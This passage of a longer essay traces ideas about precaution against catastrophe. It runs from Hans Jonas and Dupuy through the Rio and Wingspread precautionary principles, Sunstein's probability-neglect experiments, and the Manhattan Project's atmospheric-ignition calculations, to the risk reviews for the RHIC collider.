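Jonas's rule differs from maximin, as an example about war shows. Suppose that for a country under attack, surrender is worth minus 500, successful resistance is worth 10, and failed resistance, which would destroy the country, is worth minus 1,000. A follower of maximin surrenders, whatever the odds. An expected-value reasoner fights if the chance of failure is below about 50%. Jonas's leader may also fight if life after surrender would count as a supreme evil, so Jonas is less cautious than maximin about the fate of a nation. But if the country could resist only with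 a weapon that might kill everyone on Earth, Jonas forbids using it, whatever the odds and however bad surrender would be.

Jonas's argument relies heavily on the distinction between averting an evil and pursuing a good, which depends on the baseline chosen. A new vaccine is an improvement on the present state of medicine, but it also averts an evil for the people who would otherwise die of the disease. Jonas treats technological progress as a whole as a luxury, which is plausible for supersonic air travel but not for fertiliser, on which billions of people depend for food.

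Jonas compared his axiom with arguments by Descartes and Pascal. Descartes, looking for certain knowledge, treated anything doubtful as if it were false. Jonas reversed this for decisions: when a possible disaster is of the relevant kind, people should treat the doubtful as if it were certain. Pascal argued that a person should give up the brief pleasures of this life for the chance of an eternal one, since the possible gain is infinite and the sacrifice small. Jonas objected that even a short life is infinitely valuable compared with nothing at all, so Pascal's bettor risks an infinite loss on a mere possibility. He thought his own principle escaped this objection because following it never means risking nothingness, only accepting a less attractive finite life in place of a more attractive one. This reasoning holds only as long as life without the technology is secure.

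### Existence, essence and the use of fear

The axiom protects the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence, which makes the rule considerably broader. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux explain that Jonas distinguishes a duty to ensure that human beings exist from a duty concerning the kind of life they have. The second duty covers their happiness, but above all their ability to be "truly human", which for Jonas means being able to take responsibility. Drugging a population into contentment would violate the axiom if people lost this ability, even if nobody died. In the 1972 essay, Jonas worried about controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, about genetic redesign, and about greatly extending the human lifespan, which would leave few young people in the world.

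People disagree far more about what counts as a loss of humanity than about what counts as extinction, so an absolute veto is much harder to justify for the former. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux argue that Jonas wanted to keep humanity's possibilities open rather than preserve a fixed human type. On that reading, his concern is close to what economists call option value, except that he would not let anyone trade those possibilities for other benefits.

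To work out what to protect, Jonas proposes the *heuristic of fear*, a method of discovering what people value by imagining its loss. He thinks that people recognise evils more readily than goods, and that hardly anyone praises health without having seen illness. Fear of a violent death arises on its own, but the dangers of technology lie in the future, so people have to imagine them deliberately and then let themselves feel an appropriate fear on behalf of strangers not yet born. Jonas cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as a story that helps people do this.

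An imagined scenario need only be possible to serve this purpose, since it illustrates a value rather than making a prediction. A reader can learn from Huxley's novel that she cares more about freedom than comfort, even if the story is unlikely to come true. Jonas also concedes that what people fear most is not always what most deserves fear. A government can therefore use fear to identify what it would be terrible to lose, but not to judge which technologies are likely to cause the loss. A reviewer of the English edition asked, in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, whether people should take their standards for living well from the most extreme threats they face. Jonas would answer that he is describing where moral thinking should start in an emergency, but this emergency has no obvious end.

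### Bad forecasts on both sides

Refusing a technology can also lead to disaster. Jonas replies, as he does about progress, that people who forgo an improvement keep what they have. In 1979 he had reason to see that this was not always true, because he expected growing populations and rising consumption to exhaust the natural systems that support them. A society in that position may need new sources of energy or better crops just to keep what it has.

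Jonas could allow such technologies under his exception for averting a supreme evil. This works when the technology threatens only part of humanity, but not when extinction is possible whether or not it is used. For example, a technology might stop a deadly pandemic from spreading across the world, but might also accidentally kill everyone. Jonas says that people may risk losing everything to try to save what is indispensable, but also that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity. Since he counts omissions as actions, the axiom seems to forbid both using the technology and leaving it unused, an objection critics also make to precaution in general. A government would then have to judge which disaster was more likely, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

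### Which forecasts count?

Jonas gives two different answers about how well founded a catastrophic possibility must be to take priority. When he discusses momentum, he gives priority to possibilities that are "serious and sufficiently well founded" (in translation), and contrasts them with pessimistic fantasies. A few pages later, when he states the axiom, he says that mere possibilities of this kind are unacceptable risks, and that no opposing possibility makes them more acceptable.

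If a mere possibility is enough, anyone with a vivid imagination can veto any technology. The other answer is more defensible, but it requires someone to decide when a forecast is well founded, and Jonas supplies no test for that. He hoped for a science of prediction that would compare possible futures. Dinneen notes that Jonas told philosophers to listen to environmental scientists, while conceding that their predictions were still too uncertain to give firm results.

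The two answers are consistent if Jonas means that a forecast must first meet some standard of credibility, and that nobody should weigh it against benefits once it has. The decision then changes abruptly at the threshold. Suppose experts in the running example count a disaster as credible when they put its probability at 0.1% or more. At 0.09%, permission has an expected value of 9.09 and the government permits the technology. At 0.11%, permission is worth 8.89, almost the same, but the government bans it. Criminal courts accept a similar jump when they convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. They accept it partly because they must reach a verdict and partly because everybody knows the standard in advance. Jonas's rule would also need a standard that people could know in advance, and any reason for setting it at 0.1% instead of 1% would have to depend on how much the technology was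 worth.

### Warnings that succeed

Jonas foresaw that a warning would look mistaken if people heeded it and averted the disaster. He wrote that a prophecy of doom is made to prevent what it predicts, and that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. The Claremont Review of Books compares Jonas to the biblical Jonah, whose warnings saved a city by moving its people to repent.

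This is a fair defence of people whose warnings worked, but people whose warnings were groundless can use it equally well. After a ban, nobody sees what the technology would have done. Even if the technology is allowed, we learn little when the risk is small. A technology with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe will cause none 199 times out of 200, so an uneventful decade is poor evidence that the warnings were wrong.

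For some dangers, researchers can do better by checking the cause instead of waiting for the effect. Scientists could measure the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and the thinning of the ozone layer above Antarctica, so the case for restricting CFCs did not depend on what would have happened without restrictions. A warning deserves more trust if it specifies signs that people should be able to observe before the disaster than if it could only come true all at once.

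### Who would enforce the rule?

Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the necessary sacrifices. In the later chapters of the book, he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might cope better with an ecological crisis. He admired the ability of Marxist movements to inspire sacrifice, and wondered whether rulers might need Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good. Dinneen reports that the political theorist Kerry Whiteside accuses Jonas of ecological authoritarianism. If only experts understand the danger and the public won't limit itself voluntarily, rule by experts seems to follow. Whiteside adds that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communism.

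Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as another use of the heuristic of fear, in which Jonas describes the tyranny to frighten people into restraint while they can still choose it. Jonas also discusses the failings of actual communist states, and he hoped that the grim truth might inspire people without lies. The reading is ingenious and has some support in the text. But Jonas also wrote that the solution lay in austerity "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which is hard to read as only a warning.

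The rule does not require a tyrant, since a parliament could adopt it by ordinary vote. It also gives Jonas a reason to reject tyranny, which he might have developed further. A government powerful enough to control technology and consumption everywhere could take away people's freedom and responsibility for a very long time, and the axiom protects both as part of the human essence. The bad prognosis for such a government is credible, so by Jonas's own standard it should outweigh the promise of wise rule.

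### Dupuy and the certain catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up Jonas's ideas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". He thought that Jonas and the advocates of precaution had put too much emphasis on ignorance, when people often know enough about a coming disaster but fail to act because they don't believe what they know. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that the First World War had seemed both probable and impossible before it broke out, and almost natural once it had begun.

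If disbelief is the obstacle, a better estimate of the probability won't remove it. Jonas had asked people to treat a doubtful disaster as certain when making a decision. Dupuy proposed that they instead regard the catastrophe as real, as part of a future that is already fixed, and look back from it to the present to ask what they could have done.

This seems self-defeating. In the running example, if the catastrophe is certain only when the government permits the technology, the government bans it and gets 1. But if the catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, a ban also leads to minus 1,000, so the government has no reason to impose one. And if a ban prevents the catastrophe, it was never part of the future.

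Dupuy's solution relies on a different view of time. We usually imagine the future as a set of branching paths from which we choose. He described another kind of reasoning, in which people treat the future as settled and adjust to it, even though their reactions help bring it about. National economic planners do something similar when they publish a growth forecast attractive and credible enough that businesses invest accordingly and the growth occurs. Dupuy wanted the reverse, a picture of the future repellent and credible enough that people would act and keep it from coming true.

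But the picture stays credible only if the catastrophe remains possible after people have acted. Dupuy therefore left room for an accident, using nuclear deterrence as his model. Two nuclear powers may avoid war because each foresees its own destruction, and they continue to foresee it because a mistake could still cause it. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since it makes a small remaining risk part of what keeps people careful.

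His diagnosis is also about motivation, and it fits some dangers better than others. Many governments accept what climate scientists tell them and still do less than the scientists say is necessary, which looks like a failure to believe. When experts disagree about whether a technology is dangerous, treating the catastrophe as certain settles the disagreement in favour of the pessimists, because there is no known fact that people are failing to believe. A government that did this for every disaster it considered would have to treat them all as equally certain, and could rank them only by size.

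## 1992 to 2005: the precautionary principle in law and Sunstein's charge of probability neglect

Within a few years of Jonas's book, governments were writing precaution into international agreements. The United Nations adopted a strict version in its World Charter for Nature in 1982. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) dates the principle's first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted it as a guide for regulating pollutants. By 2002 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle, and the European Union had made it part of its environmental law. The versions differ so widely that two officials who both support the principle can disagree about almost every technology.

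### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known mild version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

A regulator who follows Rio can't use unsettled science as a reason not to act. She can still refuse to act because the harm is minor, because the measure costs too much for what it achieves, or because her country lacks the means. Turner and Hartzell point out that she could even do nothing and still comply, as long as she didn't cite uncertainty as her reason. In the running example, an official breaks the rule if she permits the technology because nobody has proved it dangerous, but not if she permits it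 because her best estimate of the risk is 0.1%, which gives permission an expected value of 8.99.

Weak versions of the precautionary principle hold only that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers them important and beyond reasonable objection. The excuse has done real damage, and he cites tobacco, where some remaining scientific doubt was enough to hold back a serious public health movement.

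In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger principle. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the people harmed by those products to prove what had caused the damage. They wanted whoever proposes an activity to show that it is harmless.

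| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
| Duty when the science is uncertain | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason for delay | Take precautionary measures |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No limit stated |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On whoever proposes the activity |

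A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so its effect depends on how much proof the regulator demands. If the developer in the running example must show that a catastrophe is impossible, no evidence will be enough, and the regulator bans the technology just as she would under maximin. If the developer need only show that the risk is below 0.89%, the regulator is applying the expected-value threshold and deciding doubtful cases against the developer. Even then, a developer relying on trials alone would need about 335 independent trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk is below the threshold, and nobody can run those trials if a single failure is the catastrophe.

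The Wingspread wording also doesn't define a precautionary measure, so the regulator must decide what counts as one. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and arranging in advance to repair it. A ban on genetically modified crops and a compensation fund for neighbouring farmers would both qualify, although their costs are very different. The regulator must also decide who pays, and what to do when a measure that protects the environment harms human health.

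### Why the strong principle forbids everything

Sunstein directs his logical argument only at the strong principle. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. To avoid absurdity, he adds that the risk must have at least minimal scientific plausibility.

The last premise in the argument is that regulation nearly always creates possible risks of its own. If so, the principle forbids the regulation as well as the activity. It also forbids doing nothing and any compromise between regulation and inaction. Sunstein's complaint is that the principle "leads in no direction at all", not that it is too cautious.

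Sunstein describes several ways regulation can cause harm. It can remove a benefit. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Regulation can also encourage a substitute, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal.

The last is through cost alone, because regulatory spending can make people poorer, and richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein's example is a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. The stricter limit might save as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At the lower figure, spending $200 million a year would lead to about 29 deaths a year, and at the higher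 figure, four. On balance, the stricter limit might save nearly a hundred lives a year or cause more than twenty extra deaths. Sunstein does not vouch for these estimates, and he says that researchers dispute the mechanism behind them. His argument only requires them to be plausible, because a plausible risk is enough for the strong principle to apply.

A defender of the principle could avoid the contradiction by saying that it governs activities and that a ban is not an activity, but this ignores the people a ban harms. A government that took this view would have to explain to patients why it counts deaths from an untested drug but not deaths from waiting for a drug.

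A better reply comes from the Wingspread statement itself. Sunstein's quotation stops before the closing lines, where the signatories call for an open and democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives, including no action. A regulator who did this for nuclear power would also have to examine coal, and the statement provides no way to compare the two. Sunstein answers all such refinements by arguing that once regulators weigh the risks on every side, they have replaced the principle with something more sensible.

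Defenders also argue that officials habitually neglect the environment and the distant future, and that a rule favoring both corrects this bias. Sunstein grants that this is sometimes true, but replies that environmental interests are often on both sides, as with nuclear power, and that the people harmed by precaution may be just as easy to ignore. Those who would gain most from cheaper genetically modified crops are poor, and a ban on the insecticide DDT that suits a rich country may leave a poor one without its cheapest protection against malaria.

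The paralysis argument succeeds against the principle as Sunstein defines it, but only because his definition sets almost no minimum for how serious or plausible a harm must be. Suppose a ban in the running example might raise food prices, an outcome worth minus 5. A principle that counts every possible harm forbids both the ban and the technology. If it counted only serious or irreversible damage, as the Rio wording does, it could forbid the technology alone.

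### Manson's catastrophe principle

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version of the principle restricted to disasters. According to Turner and Hartzell's summary, he found that every version has three parts: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy. Filling in these parts differently produces a new version. In his *catastrophe principle*, the damage is catastrophic and the required level of knowledge is as low as it can be, so a regulator must act if, for all anybody knows, the catastrophe might happen.

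Manson compared this with the version of Pascal's wager that warns unbelievers of eternal punishment. Critics of the wager have long raised the *many-gods objection*, which is that Pascal considered only one god. For all anyone knows, there is instead a god who rewards people for believing only what the evidence supports and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. Belief then also risks eternal loss, so the wager no longer favours it.

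The same argument applies to the catastrophe principle, because the remedy could always end in catastrophe too. A ban on a new energy source might lead to shortages, the shortages to war, and the war to a nuclear exchange. This scenario is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle does not exclude far-fetched scenarios. The problem is more serious than the one about food prices, because raising the severity threshold does not help when both outcomes are equally bad.

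Advocates of precaution can respond by requiring evidence of harm and not just the possibility of it. Turner and Hartzell object that the more evidence a regulator needs before she recognises a threat, the less often the principle applies in the cases of scientific uncertainty it was meant to handle. They conclude that nobody can make the principle precise without making it implausible.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a danger can be more than a bare possibility even when nobody can measure its probability. The chemists who first warned about CFCs could describe the reactions involved, although nobody could state the probability of serious damage. Nobody could have described a comparable mechanism for the story about the energy ban and the nuclear war. A principle that required a known mechanism, or some early sign of harm, would have covered CFCs but excluded most imagined dangers.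 To be consistent, a regulator would have to apply the same test to the dangers of her remedy, and sometimes both those and the original danger would pass.

Haller has since taken the comparison with Pascal in the other direction. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, he argues that when models of global systems predict catastrophe, self-interest alone is a reason for precaution, even for people the models don't convince. He starts from more than a bare possibility, because a scientific model supports one disaster and not its opposite. Stefánsson (2018) raises a separate problem in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. The results he proves about two plausible versions of the principle as a decision rule show how hard it is to combine such a rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Almost everything a modern society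 does, including heating its houses, may very slightly alter the chance of some catastrophe, so a government that refused all such trade-offs could not allow heating.

### Why the principle seems to help

Sunstein's second argument is a psychological explanation of why so many people find the strong principle useful even if it forbids everything. He thinks they get an answer from it because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new, so the dangers of a new crop trouble them more than the hunger it might relieve. Many also assume that nature is benign. And they judge a danger likely if examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*.

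Sunstein added a mechanism of his own in *Probability Neglect* (2002). *Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. It differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to overestimate a probability, because someone who neglects probability may know the correct figure and not use it. A nervous flyer who thinks that one flight in a thousand crashes is overestimating the risk. One who knows that crashes are extremely rare but still refuses to fly may be neglecting probability. Sunstein admits that it is often hard to tell the two apart outside a laboratory.

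His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad result, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the bad result was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They told different participants that the chance was 1%, 99% or 100%. These were the median amounts at the two lower levels:

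| Bad result | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are roughly sensible, although $1 is five times the expected loss of 20 cents. The answers about the shock are not, because if avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, and the median answer was seventy times that.

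The experiment doesn't show which of the two answers is mistaken. Sunstein concludes that people overpay to avoid a small chance of harm. But if avoiding a 1% chance of the shock is really worth $7 to someone, they should pay about $693 to avoid a 99% chance, so the same figures could mean that people pay far too little when harm is nearly certain. Common sense favours Sunstein's reading for a brief shock, but it is less of a guide for a catastrophe, which has no familiar price. The $20 penalty has an obvious price and the shock doesn't, which may partly explain why people responded differently to the two.

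### The arsenic experiments

Sunstein ran his own test on 83 law students at the University of Chicago, using questions based on the arsenic decision. He asked how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from their drinking water. Some considered a risk of one in a million and others one in 100,000. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the other half also read that it would be gruesome and intensely painful. He predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter less to students who had read the vivid description.

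Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a second round with 67 Harvard Law School students in 2008. The table gives each group's mean payment, with the median in brackets.

| | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 (25) | $133 (100) | $59 (25) | $211 (200) |
| Risk of 1 in 100,000 | $194 (100) | $241 (100) | $241 (100) | $250 (100) |
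| Ratio of the means | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

No group came close to paying ten times as much to avoid ten times the risk, and this general insensitivity is the firmest result. In Chicago, students facing the larger risk paid significantly more overall, but only about twice as much. At the rates in the first column, a million people facing the smaller risk would pay a total of $71 million to prevent one expected cancer, while 100,000 people facing the larger risk would pay only $19 million.

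The evidence that emotion makes the insensitivity worse is much weaker. The ratio was smaller after the vivid description at both universities, as Sunstein had predicted, but he reports that the difference in Chicago was not statistically significant. The difference at Harvard looks large, but the groups were very small. The smallest had 13 students, so one student changing an answer from $0 to $800 would have raised that group's mean by about $62.

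The answer sheet also biased the test towards the predicted result. Students chose from a list that ended at "$800 or more". Ten times the $71 in the first column fits on that list, but ten times the $133 in the second does not, so the average response to the vivid description could not be fully proportional if the top answer counted as $800. The actual means were well below $800, so this limit probably explains only part of the difference.

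Zeckhauser and Sunstein also ran a revised version of the shock experiment. The sums people offered to avoid a 1% risk of a shock did not differ significantly from the sums they offered to avoid a certain shock. This agrees with the earlier result, though the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the sums were equal.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Rottenstreich and Hsee thought their explanation covered hope as well as fear. In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize, 70% did, apparently because a small chance of a kiss kept more of its appeal than a small chance of $50.

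*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people in many laboratories and did not reproduce the original effect. The kiss was chosen by 51% of people when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to repeat anything from the 2001 paper. It therefore lists no attempt to repeat the shock experiment, which Sunstein relies on most. The kiss result still weakens the general theory that strong feelings of any kind make people insensitive to probability.

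Some independent evidence supports the theory for unpleasant outcomes. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) first asked 23 people in Oslo how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia or depression. Each person then made 84 choices between drugs that might cause those side effects and 84 matching choices between lotteries in which they might lose the sums they had named. Someone who valued avoiding insomnia at $18, for instance, might face a 15% chance of insomnia in one task and a 15% chance of losing $18 in the other. Participants responded less to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

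This design is better than the arsenic experiment's because each person serves as their own comparison and the prices match. But the study had only 23 volunteers, all young, and its probabilities ran from 5% to 98%, while arguments about catastrophic technologies usually concern much smaller probabilities.

People seem to have trouble telling very low probabilities apart, whether or not they are frightened. Sunstein describes a study in which people offered about the same amount for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. This insensitivity to small probabilities is well established on present evidence. Fear plausibly adds to it, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

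### What follows for a particular precaution

The experiments can support the criticism that the strength of public alarm is poor evidence of how large a risk is, but they cannot show that a given precaution is mistaken. Suppose a minister bans the technology in the running example after watching a frightening film about it, without asking how likely the catastrophe is. If the risk is 2%, she has made the right decision by expected value, although for a bad reason. If it is 0.01%, she has given up an expected 8.9. Her psychology is the same in both cases, so a critic has to estimate the risk to show that the ban is wrong.

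The experimenters also told their participants the probabilities. For many new technologies there is no agreed figure to neglect, as Sunstein acknowledges. Where regulators cannot assign probabilities, he considers it reasonable to follow maximin, and he allows that ordinary people who focus on the worst case may be doing the same when they lack information. He later developed this exception into a separate rule for catastrophes, and returned to it in his 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty. The charge of probability neglect is therefore strongest against people who refuse to use good figures, such as those for shark attacks, and it has little force against people worried about a technology with no record, unless somebody produces an estimate worth using.

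Even when officials state a figure, the public may have reason to doubt it. Someone who distrusts an agency that puts a risk at one in a million may not believe that the risk is ten times smaller than one in 100,000. Distrust could explain some of the weak response to the numbers in the arsenic experiments, but not any extra effect of the vivid description.

The same psychology can make people too relaxed. Sunstein describes research on insurance in which people treated risks below a certain level as zero and paid little or nothing to insure against them, but paid far more than the expected loss for risks above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 (one in four million) per trip. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%.

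It may be sensible for an individual to ignore a very small risk, because attention is limited, but Sunstein thinks this doesn't excuse a government for doing so. If 200 million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 400. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that people may also do too little about very likely disasters, because reducing the risk makes little difference to how they feel about an outcome they already expect.

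For catastrophic technologies, neglecting the risk may be a more serious danger than overreacting to it. Frightened people took expensive precautions after the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, and some of them probably increased their own risk by driving long distances to buy petrol. Everyone had seen the victims of those attacks on the news, whereas a catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to show. If people find such a catastrophe hard to picture, they may assume there is no danger. Jonas deliberately used fear to address this problem. Sunstein also advises governments to describe the worst case vividly and leave out the statistics when they want people to take a neglected danger seriously.

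### Asking for numbers in American law

Sunstein wants specialists and cost-benefit analysis to limit the influence of excessive public fear on the law, and he finds early signs of this approach in American court decisions. In a 1980 case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace dangers, argued that it could restrict a chemical once it found that the chemical causes cancer. The Supreme Court required the agency to show a significant risk. A plurality of the justices suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not qualify, while one in a thousand might.

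American agencies also once had to describe the worst case, and how probable it was, when they assessed a project's effect on the environment. The Reagan administration dropped this requirement in 1986 and told agencies to consider unlikely harms only where real evidence supported them. The Supreme Court accepted the change three years later, in a dispute over a development plan that might have devastated a herd of mule deer. Sunstein regards the new rule as a reasonable protection against overreaction. But he thinks environmental groups were rational to fight for the old one, since a vivid worst case attracts attention that a project's real dangers may deserve. He also concedes that worst-case analysis makes sense where nobody can assign probabilities.

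Demanding evidence has a drawback that Sunstein's examples tend to obscure. Toxicologists can often estimate a cancer risk from exposed workers or laboratory animals. But when a technology has no such record, a rule against conjecture may mean that nobody in government examines the worst case. An agency can avoid this by describing the worst case and stating plainly how weak the evidence for it is, which is close to what the older rule required.

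### Whose mistake is it?

Sunstein expanded his case in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). The legal scholar Dan Kahan and three colleagues, among them the psychologist Paul Slovic, attacked it the following year in *Fear of Democracy*. They objected that Sunstein treats citizens as trying to weigh costs and benefits but doing it badly. In their view, people judge dangers in ways that fit their idea of a good society, a tendency they call *cultural cognition*.

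They supported this with a national survey in which Americans' cultural outlooks predicted which risks they worried about. People who value equality and collective responsibility tended to see large environmental dangers, which give governments a reason to restrain industry. People who value individual freedom or traditional authority tended to doubt those dangers. On guns, however, egalitarians feared accidents and shootings, while their opponents feared being unable to defend themselves. Both groups had a vivid worst case in mind, so vividness cannot explain why they feared different things.

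Kahan and his colleagues concluded that Sunstein's insulated experts would dismiss disagreements about how to live as blunders. They also argued that experts have cultural outlooks of their own. But they did not want governments simply to obey public fear. They suggested looking for policies that people with opposed outlooks could accept without feeling that the law had rejected their way of life.

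Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a product of limited rationality, not an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence what they believe is true. Whether a chemical causes cancer does not depend on anyone's idea of a good society, so a government has no duty to act on a false belief just because a culture produced it. He had accepted in 2002 that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, for instance about whether a risk falls mainly on the poor.

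The two accounts explain different things. Culture may explain why one minister puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%, but not why either would still support the same ban if the figure were ten times smaller, or why students who had read the same description of a cancer paid so little more to avoid ten times the risk. Sunstein is right that no vote can settle the probability in the running example. But the values of 10 and minus 1,000 are not scientific findings, and experts have no special authority to choose them. If the public valued success at 100, the threshold for a ban would be 9%, and a committee that had assumed 10 without saying so would be banning technologies that the public had good reason to want.

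## 1999 to 2010: particle colliders and very small chances of destroying the world

Scientists have sometimes had to choose such a threshold for everyone alive. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released might cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

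Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in LA-602, a report for the Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. But the report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares this ending with the caveats OpenAI published with GPT-4. The surviving copy of LA-602 dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so its call for further work does not prove that anyone ignored a written request for more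 research.

Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would supposedly have stopped the bomb if the chance of it destroying the world had been greater than about three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in 1959 and said the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

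The story is doubtful. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out that nobody could derive such a figure from LA-602. He still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, since Compton never corrected the article. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made the number up and insisted that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. The Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

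Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that is close to Jonas's axiom and rules out the test even at one chance in a billion. A limit of three in a million, however, allows the test at any lower probability. If Buck's account is right, Compton's decision was closer to expected-value reasoning than to Jonas's axiom.

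### How a collider might destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but added that the collider might conceivably make particles called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts that his reply, which was meant to calm fears about black holes, seems to have started fears about strangelets.

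A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it and grow. It might eventually convert the Earth into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius. Physicists also considered whether a collision might disturb empty space. If the present vacuum is not the most stable one possible, a violent enough collision might start a change that spreads through the universe at the speed of light.

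Brookhaven's director appointed a committee, including Wilczek, to examine these fears. Its published report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), set out four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to be dangerous, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. The committee thought each condition unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect that the lumps would be negatively charged or that RHIC could make them.

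### What cosmic rays can rule out

The committee also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles that include heavy nuclei, have been colliding with each other and with other matter in space for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has destroyed the vacuum. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the number of comparable cosmic-ray collisions limits the chance of a vacuum disaster to about 2 in 10³⁶.

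Strangelets are harder to rule out. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays have been hitting its iron-bearing surface directly for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet made there might be moving so fast that it would break apart when it hit other nuclei, whereas one made in a head-on collision between two beams could be almost at rest.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any slow strangelets they produced would drift into the gas from which stars form. A strangelet would then destroy the resulting star in something like a supernova.

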